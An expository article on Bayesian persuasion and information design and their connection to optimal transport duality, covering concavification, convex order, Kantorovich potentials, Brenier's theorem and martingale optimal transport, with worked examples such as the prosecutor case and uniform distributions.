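# Optimal transport duality in Bayesian persuasion and information design

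## The persuasion problem and the posterior mean

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory that studies how people use disclosure to influence others. A sender decides what a receiver will be able to learn about some uncertain fact. The receiver draws correct inferences from what she learns, then takes an action that both of them care about. Since about 2018, economists have solved many such problems with optimal transport, the mathematical theory of moving mass from one arrangement to another at least cost. They rely above all on its duality theory, in which a system of prices certifies that no cheaper plan exists. Two recurring questions are how such prices identify the best way to disclose information and what conditions a transport plan must satisfy to count as a disclosure rule.

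### Sender, receiver and signal

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A sender and a receiver share a prior belief μ0 about an unknown state of the world ω. Before anyone knows the state, the sender chooses a signal, which is a rule for what message to send in each state, possibly at random. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, forms a posterior belief μ by Bayes's rule, and takes the action that maximizes her expected utility. If two actions tie, she takes the one the sender prefers, a convention that guarantees a best signal exists.

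The model's strong assumption is commitment, meaning that once the sender has chosen the rule, he can neither change it nor suppress a message he dislikes. The sender has less power in earlier models of strategic communication. In the best known, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, he already knows the state and may send any message he likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is a fair approximation where the law requires disclosure, where a school must apply a published grading policy, or where a medical journal accepts only trials registered before patients were enrolled. They also prove that the sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any alternative communication game, so the model gives an upper bound on his gain even where the assumption fails.

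What the sender cares about, in the end, is the belief he produces. Write V(μ) for his expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. A signal produces different posteriors with different probabilities, that is, a distribution τ over beliefs. Bayes's rule imposes one requirement on τ, called Bayes plausibility: the posteriors must average back to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it imposes nothing else. Given any Bayes-plausible τ, let the sender use the message s in state ω with probability

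μ_s(ω) · τ(μ_s) / μ0(ω),

where μ_s is the belief that s should produce. This signal induces exactly τ. The sender can therefore forget about messages and choose τ directly, so as to maximise the average of V subject to Bayes plausibility.

The solution can be read off the graph of V over the set of beliefs. By mixing posteriors, the sender can reach any average of points on the graph, provided the beliefs average to μ0. The height of the highest such point is the value of his problem. As μ0 varies, these highest points trace out the concave closure of V, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below V. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used the same construction for repeated games of incomplete information and called it concavification. The sender does best to reveal nothing if V is concave and everything if V is convex.

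### The prosecutor

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The defendant is guilty with prior probability 0.3. The judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally, so she convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report its outcome in full.

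An uninformative investigation yields no convictions, since guilt is less likely than innocence. A perfectly informative one yields a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation returns the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. The message "guilty" then arrives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of the defendants who receive it are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

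Under the optimal signal, the judge is certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. If any acquitted defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could move them into the convicted group and gain convictions without making the judge less willing to convict. If the judge strictly preferred to convict that group, the prosecutor could add a few more innocent defendants to it without changing her decision.

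If innocence is coded as 0 and guilt as 1, the receiver's posterior probability of guilt is also her posterior mean of the state, x. The prosecutor's payoff is v(x) = 1 for x ≥ 1/2 and v(x) = 0 for x < 1/2. The optimal signal produces a posterior mean of 0 with probability 0.4 and 1/2 with probability 0.6. These average to the prior mean, 0.3, as Bayes' rule requires. The concave closure of v is 2x for x ≤ 1/2 and 1 for x > 1/2, so its value at 0.3 is 0.6.

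One can also check the answer without a graph. The line 2x is never below v(x), so under any signal the probability of conviction is at most the average of 2x. Posterior means average to the prior mean, 0.3, so this bound is always 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The signal above reaches the bound, so it is optimal.

### When only the mean matters

The posterior mean x determines the receiver's whole belief only when there are two states, but in many models with more states it is still all the sender needs to track. Suppose the receiver picks a number a and loses (a − ω)². Her expected loss is (a − x)² plus the variance of her belief. Her choice does not affect the variance, so she chooses a = x. If the sender cares only about a, his payoff is a function v(x) of the posterior mean.

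*Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) reaches the same form from a yes-or-no decision. The receiver has a private threshold r and gets ω − r from acting and 0 from not acting, so she acts exactly when r ≤ x. If the sender only wants her to act, and r is independent of the state with distribution function G, then v(x) = G(x). In both cases, the difference between the receiver's payoffs from any two actions is affine in the state (a constant plus a multiple of ω). Under squared loss, the term ω² is the same for every action and drops out. *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) lets the payoff depend on any finite list of averages, or moments. If the receiver responds to both the mean and the variance, one can take the pair (ω, ω²) as a new two-dimensional state, and the problem is again about posterior means. Such problems are called moment persuasion.

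Reducing a signal to its posterior means discards information. Suppose the state ω is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a signal reveals only whether ω = 0. The receiver's posterior mean is 0 after either message, just as if she had learned nothing. Someone betting on whether ω = 0 would value this signal, but someone choosing a under squared loss would not. Curello and Sinander (2022) make the general point in *The comparative statics of persuasion*: Blackwell's ranking of signals reflects the preferences of every expected-utility decision-maker, while a ranking by posterior means reflects only the preferences of those who care about the state through its mean. The mean is in general not enough when the sender's or the receiver's utility is nonlinear in the state, even after setting aside terms that no action can change. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*,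 describe that case as "far less well understood".

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when only the mean matters, the sender can gain from persuasion exactly when the concave closure of v lies above v at the prior mean. But the closure can overstate how much he gains. Take the states −1, 0 and 1 again, a receiver with squared loss who may choose any a between −1 and 1, and a sender with payoff a². The concave closure of x² on [−1, 1] is the constant 1. For an expected payoff of 1, every message would have to make the receiver certain of −1 or certain of 1, which no signal can do when the true state is 0. Since x² is convex, full disclosure is optimal, and with equal probabilities it gives the sender an expected payoff of 2/3.

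The shortcut fails because it requires only that the posterior means average to the prior mean. In the example, a distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at 1 meets this requirement, although it is more spread out than the distribution of the state.

### Which laws of the posterior mean are feasible

The right requirement is convex order. A distribution ν is below μ0 in convex order if

∫ φ dν ≤ ∫ φ dμ0 for every convex function φ.

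Affine functions and their negatives are convex, so the two distributions must have the same mean. Convex functions have higher expectations under more dispersed distributions, so the inequality also requires ν to be no more dispersed than μ0. Economists call ν a mean-preserving contraction of μ0, and μ0 a mean-preserving spread of ν. For states in [0, 1], let F and G be the distribution functions of ν and μ0. The condition then holds if and only if the integral of F from 0 to t is at most the integral of G from 0 to t for every t in [0, 1], with equality at t = 1.

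The prosecutor's signal satisfies the integral condition. For t between 0 and 1, the integral of the distribution function from 0 to t is 0.7t under the prior. For the posterior means, it is 0.4t up to t = 1/2 and t − 0.3 afterwards, which is below 0.7t for 0 < t < 1 and equal to it at t = 1. The forbidden distribution on −1 and 1 violates the convex-function condition, because the average of φ(x) = |x| is 1 under that distribution and only 2/3 under the prior in that example.

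The central theorem is that a distribution ν is the law of the posterior mean under some signal if and only if ν is below μ0 in convex order. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, gives an exact statement and a complete proof, under the mild condition that the sender has a randomising device independent of the state.

Necessity follows from Jensen's inequality. If x is the posterior mean, then x = E[ω | x], so φ(x) ≤ E[φ(ω) | x] for every convex φ. Taking expectations gives ∫ φ dν ≤ ∫ φ dμ0.

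Sufficiency is harder, but the courtroom example shows the idea. The law of posterior means there puts mass 0.4 at 0 and mass 0.6 at 1/2. Splitting the mass at 1/2 evenly, with 0.3 going to 0 and 0.3 to 1, preserves the mean and gives the prior, 0.7 at 0 and 0.3 at 1. Reversing the split gives the signal. Of the 0.7 mass of innocent defendants, 0.3 came from 1/2, so an innocent defendant should receive the message "guilty" with probability 3/7, as in the optimal investigation. In general, whenever ν is below μ0 in convex order, some mean-preserving spread turns ν into μ0. This spread defines a joint distribution of x and ω that satisfies the martingale constraint, meaning that the mean of ω given x equals x. The conditional distribution of x given ω is then a signal, and each message x is the receiver's posterior mean.

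Economists usually credit the theorem to Volker Strassen, as Dworczak and Kolotilin do. *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (Strassen, 1965) gives the conditions under which a sequence of distributions can be the successive distributions of a martingale. Sinander objects that this is a different result. Strassen's theorem starts from two distributions and produces some pair of random variables that have them, whereas in an economic model the state is given and the sender can choose only the message. Sinander gets from Strassen's result to the one economists need with a standard transfer theorem from probability, and cites earlier versions of the right result in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya (1929) and Blackwell (1951). He grants that the feasible set is the same either way, so the dispute does not affect the economics. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) had already reached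 the characterisation by combining Blackwell's theorem with Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's representation of a random variable by the integral of its distribution function.

The theorem assumes that the receiver starts with only the prior. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, studies a receiver who already has some information. Her final posterior means must be at least as dispersed as her initial ones, which adds a second bound to the theorem's. Sorokin proves that, for a state with positive density, the two bounds suffice only if she initially knows which interval of some partition contains the state and nothing more (an interval may be a single point). Otherwise they may not suffice, because an early observation may have ruled out all high states. No later message can then raise her mean above the states she still considers possible, and the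 distribution of her initial means does not determine which states those are.

### Too many states for a graph

Concavification is exact for any number of states but practical only for very few. With n states, a belief has n − 1 free coordinates, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that one can easily draw V only when there are two or three states. If the state can be any number in an interval, the set of beliefs is infinite-dimensional. Dworczak and Kolotilin call concavification conceptually attractive but "not always a tractable approach".

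Suppose the quality ω of a drug is uniform on [0, 1], and a regulator approves the drug when the posterior mean is at least 0.7. The concave closure of v over the mean, evaluated at the prior mean 1/2, is 5/7, or about 0.71. The sender cannot achieve this value, because doing so would require making the regulator certain, with probability 2/7, that quality is exactly 0, and a uniform prior gives that state zero probability. The optimum is 0.6. If approval has probability q, the average quality of approved drugs is highest when they are the top fraction q of all drugs, and that average is 1 − q/2. It must be at least 0.7, so q is at most 0.6. Pooling all qualities above 0.4 into one message attains this bound. This argument is short because v has a single step. For a general v, the sender must search over every distribution below the prior in convex order.

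Duality replaces the search for a distribution over infinitely many infinite-dimensional beliefs with a search for a single function on the state space. In a footnote to the working-paper version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) observe that the concave closure at μ0 is also the lowest value that an affine function can take at μ0 while staying at or above V at every belief. An affine function of beliefs assigns a number p(ω) to each state, and its value at a belief is the average of these numbers under that belief. The line 2x in the prosecutor's problem, for example, assigns 0 to innocence and 2 to guilt. The function p is called the price function. If its average is at least V at every belief, then any signal whose payoff equals the average price under the prior is optimal.

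Kolotilin's formulation is closer still to optimal transport. The sender chooses a joint distribution of messages and states whose marginal on states is the prior. The sender's payoff is linear in this distribution, so the problem is a linear program, and its dual gives the conditions under which a proposed signal is optimal. Leonid Kantorovich also formulated the problem of moving mass at least cost as linear optimisation over joint distributions with given marginals.

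## Optimal transport and its potentials, from Monge to c-convex functions

In 1781 Gaspard Monge studied how to move earth from an excavation to an embankment with the least carriage. Cayley (1883), in *On Monge's "Mémoire sur la théorie des déblais et des remblais"*, restated the problem as matching each small element of one region with an equal element of another region of the same area, so that the sum of mass times distance is as small as possible. Cayley remarked that nobody could write down a function for the calculus to minimise. Monge instead compared pairs of routes. If earth goes from A to a and from B to b along lines that cross, then sending A to b and B to a shortens the total distance, so routes in an optimal plan never cross. The modern theory extends this exchange argument to any number of routes and to costs other than distance.

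### From maps to couplings

In modern notation, mass starts with distribution μ0 over locations ω and must end with distribution ν over locations x. Moving one unit from ω to x costs c(x, ω). Monge's problem is to choose a map T that sends each ω to a single destination T(ω), turns μ0 into ν, and minimises the total cost ∫ c(T(ω), ω) dμ0(ω). Monge himself used the distance |x − ω| as the cost. *Five lectures on optimal transportation* (McCann and Guillen, 2010) describes the task as deciding which iron mines should supply which factories.

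An admissible map may not exist. If one mine produces two tonnes of ore and two factories need one tonne each, the mine has to split its output, but a map must send all of it to one factory. Even when admissible maps exist, the total cost is not linear in T, and the average of two admissible maps is usually not admissible.

Kantorovich's *On the Translocation of Masses* (1942) removed these difficulties by allowing the mass at each location to be split. The planner chooses a coupling π, a joint distribution of x and ω with marginals ν and μ0, to minimise ∫ c(x, ω) dπ. This cost is linear in π, and the average of two couplings is again a coupling. A map is the special case in which all the mass at ω goes to one x. Persuasion needs this freedom because the prosecutor's optimal investigation is not a map, since it splits the innocent defendants between two messages.

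A cost-minimizing coupling exists under weak conditions. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, require only that c be lower semicontinuous (it may jump down at a point but not up) and bounded below by an integrable function of the form a(x) + b(ω). They also note that Kantorovich came to the problem in 1938 without knowing of Monge's work and made the connection only in 1948.

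### Prices at the mines and at the factories

Imagine that an outside firm offers to buy all the ore at the mines and sell it back at the factories. It pays p(ω) per tonne at mine ω and charges ζ(x) per tonne at factory x. The planner will refuse any deal that costs her more than shipping the ore herself, so the firm must respect

ζ(x) − p(ω) ≤ c(x, ω) for every x and ω.

Under this constraint, the firm maximizes its profit, ∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0. This is Kantorovich's dual problem, and p and ζ are its potentials. In *Optimal Pricing for Optimal Transport*, p is what a distributor pays the producer and ζ is what the consumer pays the distributor. Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Stability in Optimal Transport*, treats the inequality as a no-arbitrage condition, meaning that nobody can profit by buying at one place, paying the freight and selling at another.

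Suppose two mines each produce one tonne and two factories each need one. Shipping a tonne from mine 1 costs $2 to factory 1 and $5 to factory 2. Shipping from mine 2 costs $4 to either factory. The cheapest plan sends mine 1's tonne to factory 1 and mine 2's to factory 2, for a total of $6. Prices of $10 at both mines, $12 at factory 1 and $14 at factory 2 prove this. The price difference equals the shipping cost on the two routes in use and is smaller on the other two ($4 against $5, and $2 against $4), so every plan costs at least $12 + $14 − $20 = $6. The same proof works if we add a constant to all four prices, or if we change the price at mine 2 to anything between $8 and $11 and keep the price at factory 2 $4 higher.

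The general proof takes one line. For any admissible prices and any coupling π,

∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0 = ∫ [ζ(x) − p(ω)] dπ ≤ ∫ c(x, ω) dπ.

The equality holds because π has marginals ν and μ0, and the inequality is the no-arbitrage condition averaged over π. Every admissible price system therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan, which is weak duality. The gap between the two sides is the average under π of the nonnegative function c(x, ω) − ζ(x) + p(ω), so it is zero exactly when ζ(x) − p(ω) = c(x, ω) for π-almost every pair. When this condition, called complementary slackness, holds, the plan and the prices are both optimal. The pairs at which equality holds form the contact set, and an optimal plan uses only those pairs. In the courtroom example, we used the line 2x in the same way to show that the prosecutor's signal is optimal.

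It remains to see why some price system attains the bound. McCann and Guillen explain this with a zero-sum game. A planner chooses any nonnegative shipments π, whether or not they match supply and demand, and a price-setter chooses p and ζ. The planner pays the price-setter

∫ [c(x, ω) − ζ(x) + p(ω)] dπ + ∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0.

If the planner announces her shipments first and they leave some factory short or some mine with unsold ore, the price-setter can choose prices that make the payment as large as he likes. She therefore announces a coupling and pays its cost. If the price-setter announces first and the price difference on some route exceeds the freight, the planner can drive the payment to minus infinity by shipping unlimited amounts along it. He therefore keeps every price difference at or below the freight and collects the firm's profit. Since the payment is linear in each player's choice,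 an infinite-dimensional version of John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not matter, so the lowest cost equals the highest profit. According to Galichon and Henry, the two values are equal whenever the existence conditions they give hold, and optimal prices exist if, in addition, the lowest cost is finite and c(x, ω) is at most the sum of an integrable function of x and an integrable function of ω.

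### c-convex functions

A firm that has chosen its factory prices ζ should pay as little as it can at the mines. The lowest admissible price at ω is

p(ω) = sup over x of [ζ(x) − c(x, ω)],

which is the best price, net of freight, that the ore at ω could fetch at any factory. Functions of this form are called c-convex, as Lee (2010) defines them in *A Remark on the Potentials of Optimal Transport Maps*. In the other direction, the highest factory price compatible with p is

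ζ(x) = inf over ω of [p(ω) + c(x, ω)],

the cheapest delivered price at x. Each formula is a c-transform. Applying them in turn can only raise the firm's profit, and Trevisan shows that the process stops almost at once: after one transform in each direction, further rounds change nothing. The firm can therefore restrict itself to c-convex p, with ζ as its transform, and the search for two functions becomes a search for one. Galichon and Henry work with −p, which they call c-concave, so the same results appear in the literature under both names.

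The name c-convex comes from ordinary convexity. A closed convex function is the upper envelope of its tangents, which are affine. A c-convex function p is the upper envelope of the functions ω ↦ ζ(x) − c(x, ω), one for each x. When c is affine in ω, these functions are also affine, so p is convex in the usual sense.

A coupling is optimal if and only if it puts all its mass on the contact set of some c-convex function. Sufficiency follows from weak duality, and necessity from the existence of optimal prices. In economic terms, a plan is cheapest exactly when there are factory prices at which every mine owner, acting alone, would choose to ship her ore where the plan ships it.

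### Rerouting in cycles

One can also recognise an optimal plan without mentioning prices. Take any finite list of matched pairs (x₁, ω₁), …, (x_k, ω_k) and let each factory take its ore from the next mine on the list, with the last factory taking ore from ω₁. A set of pairs is c-cyclically monotone if no such rearrangement lowers the total, that is, if

c(x₁, ω₁) + … + c(x_k, ω_k) ≤ c(x₁, ω₂) + … + c(x_k, ω₁)

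for every list drawn from the set. Beiglböck and Schachermayer (2008), in *Duality for Borel measurable cost functions*, describe such a plan as one that "cannot be enhanced by means of cyclical rerouting". The pairs that an optimal plan uses must have this property (for continuous costs, say). If some cycle were cheaper, the planner could shift a little mass around it. Every mine would still ship the same amount and every factory would receive the same amount, but the cost would be lower.

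Monge's exchange of two routes is the case k = 2, and checking that case alone does not guarantee optimality in general. Suppose three mines lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, each supplies a factory a quarter-turn anticlockwise from it, and the cost is squared distance. Swapping the factories of any two mines leaves the total cost unchanged. Rotating all three assignments, so that each mine supplies the factory 30 degrees clockwise from it, cuts the total from 6 to about 0.8.

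The converse, that a c-cyclically monotone plan is optimal, requires building prices out of the plan. Fix one matched pair (x₀, ω₀) and suppose that mine ω gains a tonne while mine ω₀ loses one. The new ore can go to some factory x_n, which frees a tonne at its old supplier ω_n. That tonne can go to another factory, and so on, until a tonne from ω₁ reaches x₀ and replaces the missing one. Let p(ω) be the largest saving that any such chain achieves:

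p(ω) = sup over chains of Σ [c(x_i, ω_i) − c(x_i, ω_{i+1})], with i from 0 to n and ω_{n+1} = ω.

This is the value of a tonne at ω relative to a tonne at ω₀. Cyclical monotonicity ensures that p(ω₀) = 0, because a chain that returned to ω₀ with a saving would be a cheaper cycle, and repeating it would make the supremum infinite. If (x, ω) is a matched pair, any chain ending at ω can be extended by one step to any other mine ω′. Hence p(ω′) + c(x, ω′) ≥ p(ω) + c(x, ω) for every ω′, so ω is a cheapest supplier of x at these prices. The plan therefore lies in the contact set of p, and weak duality implies that it is optimal. Kantorovich's 1942 note already contained a construction of this kind. He added that a failed attempt to build the potential shows how to lower the cost.

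Ralph Tyrrell Rockafellar proved the version for convex functions in 1966, showing that a set of pairs lies in the graph of the subgradients of a convex function if and only if it is cyclically monotone for the cost −x·ω. Jean-Charles Rochet applied the general condition to incentive theory in 1987. Suppose a seller wants a buyer of type ω, who values x at −c(x, ω) in money, to choose the good x(ω), but cannot observe the type. Rochet showed that some tariff makes the intended good optimal for every type if and only if the pairs (x(ω), ω) are c-cyclically monotone. The tariff on x is −ζ(x), and the surplus of a buyer of type ω is p(ω). McCann (2012), in *A glimpse into the differential topology and geometry of optimal transport*, notes that Kantorovich's duality follows from this theorem, which supplies the potentials once optimal plans are known to be c-cyclically monotone.

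### From the potential back to the map

Kantorovich's relaxation gives a coupling, and one would like to know when that coupling is a map after all. Take a pair (x, ω) that an optimal plan uses. As a function of ω′, the delivered price p(ω′) + c(x, ω′) is never below ζ(x) and equals it at ω′ = ω. It therefore has a minimum there, and wherever the derivatives exist,

∇p(ω) = −∇_ω c(x, ω).

If a mine at ω moves slightly, the price p(ω) of its ore changes, to first order, by the freight saved on the way to its factory at x. This gives the equation ∇p(ω) = −∇_ω c(x, ω), in which x is the only unknown once the potential p and the cost c are given. The twist condition is that, for each ω, different destinations x give different values of ∇_ω c(x, ω). The equation then has at most one solution, so all the mass at ω goes to a single point T(ω).

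Twist must be combined with some smoothness to determine T. If the slope of c in ω has a local bound that does not depend on x, then p is locally Lipschitz, because it is an upper envelope of functions whose slopes share that bound. By Rademacher's theorem, p is then differentiable except on a set of zero volume. If μ0 has a density, it puts no mass on that set, and the equation determines T almost everywhere. McCann and Guillen conclude that the optimal coupling is unique and is a map. Without a density, μ0 may put mass at a kink of p, where the equation fails and mass can split, as in the two-tonne mine.

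Any cost h(x − ω) with h smooth and strictly convex satisfies the twist condition. An additive cost a(x) + b(ω) violates it because ∇_ω c does not depend on x, and every coupling has the same total cost.

### Squared distance and Brenier's theorem

For squared distance, c-convexity reduces to ordinary convexity. Expanding the square gives

|x − ω|² = |x|² + |ω|² − 2x·ω.

The marginals determine the averages of the first two terms, so the planner need only minimise the average of −x·ω. With that cost the potential is p(ω) = sup over x of [ζ(x) + x·ω], an upper envelope of affine functions, so p is convex. Since ∇_ω c = −x, the twist condition holds, and the equation for the map becomes

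T(ω) = ∇p(ω).

If μ0 has a density and both μ0 and ν have finite variance, exactly one map from μ0 to ν is optimal for squared distance, and it is the gradient of a convex function. This is Brenier's theorem, which Yann Brenier published in 1987 and 1991. Several others found parts of the result at about the same time. In 1995 Robert McCann showed that a unique gradient of a convex function carries μ0 to ν even when the variances are infinite and the transport problem may have no finite value. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) proves Brenier's theorem by first using Rockafellar's theorem to obtain a convex function whose subgradients contain the optimal coupling. It then uses the fact that this function is differentiable almost everywhere.

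The theorem can also be used to check that a map is optimal, because the gradient of a convex function is an optimal map from μ0 to the distribution it produces, if the variances are finite. On the line, the gradient of a convex function is nondecreasing, so the best plan for squared distance matches each quantile of μ0 with the same quantile of ν. Galichon and Henry show that this rule is optimal on the line for every submodular cost, a class that includes all convex functions of x − ω. For these costs, checking pairs of points is enough to establish optimality, which is not generally true in the plane.

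### Distance and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula

When the cost is Monge's own, |x − ω|, the two prices collapse into one. Each function ζ(x) − |x − ω| is 1-Lipschitz in ω, meaning that its slope is at most 1 in absolute value, and so is their upper envelope p. The best factory price at x is then the infimum over ω of p(ω) + |x − ω|. Taking ω = x shows that it is at most p(x), and the Lipschitz bound shows that it is no less. So ζ = p, and

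lowest mean distance = max over 1-Lipschitz φ of [∫ φ dν − ∫ φ dμ0].

This is Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Ore has a single price φ at each location, the price cannot rise faster than the freight cost, and ore travels only along lines on which the price rises as fast as the freight cost. Probabilists call the left-hand side the Wasserstein distance of order 1, although Galichon and Henry point out that Kantorovich introduced it.

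The theorem in Kantorovich's note uses a single potential. It states that a plan is optimal if and only if there is a function U with |U(x) − U(ω)| ≤ c(x, ω) everywhere and U(x) − U(ω) = c(x, ω) wherever mass moves from ω to x. Kantorovich stated it for any continuous nonnegative cost, which is too general. With squared distance on an interval, the inequality implies that U has zero slope everywhere, so U is constant and the equality fails for any plan that moves mass. In general, the theorem needs two potentials, but one is enough when the cost is a distance.

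Monge's cost also fails the twist condition. The gradient of |x − ω| with respect to ω is the unit vector pointing from x to ω, which gives the direction in which mass travels but not the distance. Cayley had noticed that if two equal segments lie on the same straight line, the total distance is the same however the elements of one are matched to those of the other. The optimal plan is therefore rarely unique, and even proving that an optimal map exists took a long time. McCann and Guillen recount that Vladimir Sudakov's 1979 proof relied on a claim that turned out to be correct only in the plane, and that several teams later gave complete proofs in higher dimensions.

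### Moving one interval onto another

Let μ0 be uniform on [0, 1] and ν uniform on [1/4, 3/4]. Matching quantiles gives the map

T(ω) = 1/4 + ω/2,

which is the derivative of the convex function ω/4 + ω²/4. By Brenier's theorem it is the only optimal map for squared distance. Each point moves by |ω − 1/2|/2, so the mean squared distance is one quarter of the variance of μ0, or 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48.

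One can confirm this by completing the square, a method that Trevisan uses for maps that stretch or shrink a distribution. For all x and ω,

(x − ω)² = 2(x − 1/4 − ω/2)² + (ω − 1/2)²/2 − (x − 1/2)².

The last two terms are −p(ω) and ζ(x), with prices p(ω) = −(ω − 1/2)²/2 and ζ(x) = −(x − 1/2)². Under any coupling, they average 1/24 and −1/48, which sum to 1/48. The remaining term is never negative and is zero only when x = T(ω). The mean squared distance under any coupling is therefore 1/48 plus twice the mean squared deviation of x from T(ω). For example, the order-reversing map 3/4 − ω/2 has a mean squared distance of 3/16, nine times the minimum.

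For plain distance, T is still optimal, and the mean distance is 1/8, half the average of |ω − 1/2|. The 1-Lipschitz function |ω − 1/2| certifies this, because its average is 1/4 under μ0 and 1/8 under ν, a difference of 1/8. (The corresponding price is the negative of this function, so ore is most expensive in the middle and moves towards it.) But T is no longer the only optimal map. Another leaves every point of [1/4, 3/4] where it is, moves [0, 1/4] to the right by 1/4, and moves [3/4, 1] to the left by 1/4. Half the mass travels a distance of 1/4, so the mean distance is again 1/8, but the mean squared distance rises to 1/32. Neither map is yet a disclosure rule, because the states that go to a given x do not in general average to x.

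## When a transport map is a disclosure rule

A signal, like a transport plan, is a coupling, in this case of states ω with posterior means x. Unlike a transport planner, however, the sender cannot freely choose which states go to which x, because the receiver infers x from the message and the disclosure rule. A coupling therefore describes a signal only if it satisfies the martingale constraint E[ω | x] = x, which a plan chosen only to minimize transport cost will usually violate.

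Let μ0 again be uniform on [0, 1] and ν uniform on [1/4, 3/4], and suppose a sender announces the value of the optimal map, 1/4 + ω/2. A receiver who hears 0.3 infers that the state is 0.1. The announcement reveals every state, so the posterior mean is ω, and its distribution is uniform on [0, 1], not ν. The other map that minimises plain distance, which leaves the middle half in place and moves the outer quarters inwards by 1/4, also fails to produce ν. A receiver who hears 0.3 from it knows that the state is 0.05 or 0.3 with equal probability, so her posterior mean is 0.175.

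The sender can produce a signal with the right law by announcing the remainder when ω is divided by 1/2. A receiver who hears 0.05 knows that the state is 0.05 or 0.55, with equal odds, so her posterior mean is 0.3. A remainder r gives the posterior mean r + 1/4, so the posterior means are uniform on [1/4, 3/4]. The signal maps states to posterior means by moving the lower half of the states up by 1/4 and the upper half down by 1/4.

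A map from ω to x can thus be a signal if it pools states in the right proportions, but a map from x to ω works only if the signal reveals everything. If x determined a single state T(x), the mean of the state given x would be T(x), and the constraint would force T(x) = x. Beiglböck and Juillet (2012) make the same observation about martingales in general in *On a problem of optimal transport under marginal martingale constraints*.

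### Squared distance cannot choose between signals

Under the martingale constraint, the average of xω is the average of x·E[ω | x], which is the average of x². Expanding the square then gives

E[(ω − x)²] = E[ω²] − E[x²],

and since x and ω have the same mean, the right-hand side is the variance of the state minus the variance of the posterior mean. For the uniform pair it is 1/12 − 1/48 = 1/16. Every feasible coupling of this pair has that mean squared distance. Brenier's map costs only 1/48, but it is not feasible.

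A second signal has the same distribution. The sender announces 3/4 − 2ω when the state is below 1/4 and (8ω + 1)/12 when it is above. A receiver who hears x considers two states possible, 3/8 − x/2 with probability 1/4 and 3x/2 − 1/8 with probability 3/4, so the expected state is x. This signal moves some states hardly at all and others by as much as 3/4, whereas the modulo signal moves every state by exactly 1/4. The mean squared distance between the state and the announcement is 1/16 for both.

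So all signals with a given law of posterior means have the same expected quadratic cost, which is the cost that selects a unique map in Brenier's theorem. The signals can differ under other costs. The mean of |ω − x| is 1/4 under the modulo signal and 3/16 under the second signal, and the mean of (ω − x)³ is 0 under the first and −3/128 under the second. A sender whose payoff is v(x) is indifferent between the two signals because they give x the same law, but a sender who also cares which states lead to which action may prefer one of them.

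### Martingale optimal transport

Martingale optimal transport seeks the coupling of two given distributions that minimizes expected transport cost subject to E[ω | x] = x. A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value equals its current value; here x comes first and ω second. The problem comes from finance. Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner (2011), in *Model-independent Bounds for Option Prices*, consider an asset whose price is x at one date and ω at a later one. The market prices of call options at every strike determine the distribution of the asset's price at each date, but not how the two prices are related. If interest is zero and there is no arbitrage, the asset's price must be a martingale. The lowest and highest average payoffs over all martingale couplings therefore bound the price of any contract whose payoff depends on the asset's prices at both dates.

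Beiglböck and Juillet studied the shape of the optimal couplings. A martingale coupling of ν and μ0 exists exactly when ν is below μ0 in convex order, which restates the feasibility theorem for signals. When ν is concentrated on finitely many points, their proof also builds a signal step by step. The first point x, with mass α, is assigned a slice of μ0 between two quantiles that has mass α and mean x. The rest of μ0 is still above the rest of ν in convex order, so the step can be repeated until no points are left. If the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the posterior mean is to be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal odds, the slice for 0.4 is [0.15, 0.65]. The remaining states average 0.6, so the sender only needs to say whether the state lies in that interval.

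Monge's exchange argument needs a change as well. If two messages swap a single state each, both posterior means move, so an admissible exchange must preserve the mean of the states behind every message. The smallest useful one involves three states, ω₁ < ω₂ < ω₃. Suppose message x pools ω₁ and ω₃ while a higher message x′ receives ω₂, and write ω₂ = λω₁ + (1 − λ)ω₃. Move a little of ω₂ from x′ to x, and replace it at x′ with ω₁ and ω₃ in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Neither mean changes. If the cost is h(ω − x) and the derivative of h is strictly convex, as for the cube, the exchange lowers the total, because the extra cost of receiving the two outer states instead of the middle one,

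λh(ω₁ − x) + (1 − λ)h(ω₃ − x) − h(ω₂ − x),

falls as x rises. An optimal coupling therefore never contains this pattern. Beiglböck and Juillet prove that exactly one martingale coupling avoids it, and they call it the left-curtain coupling. For the uniform pair it is the second signal above, so no feasible coupling has a mean cube below −3/128.

### The extra multiplier

The martingale constraint holds if and only if ∫ q(x)(ω − x) dπ = 0 for every bounded function q. The dual problem therefore has a multiplier q(x) for each x, next to the two potentials, and the no-arbitrage condition becomes

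ζ(x) − p(ω) + q(x)(ω − x) ≤ c(x, ω) for every x and ω.

The new term averages to zero under every feasible coupling, so ∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0 is still a lower bound on the cost of every feasible coupling. In the financial interpretation, ζ and −p are the payoffs of two portfolios of options, and q(x) is the number of units of the asset that a trader holds between the two dates, which gains the trader q(x)(ω − x).

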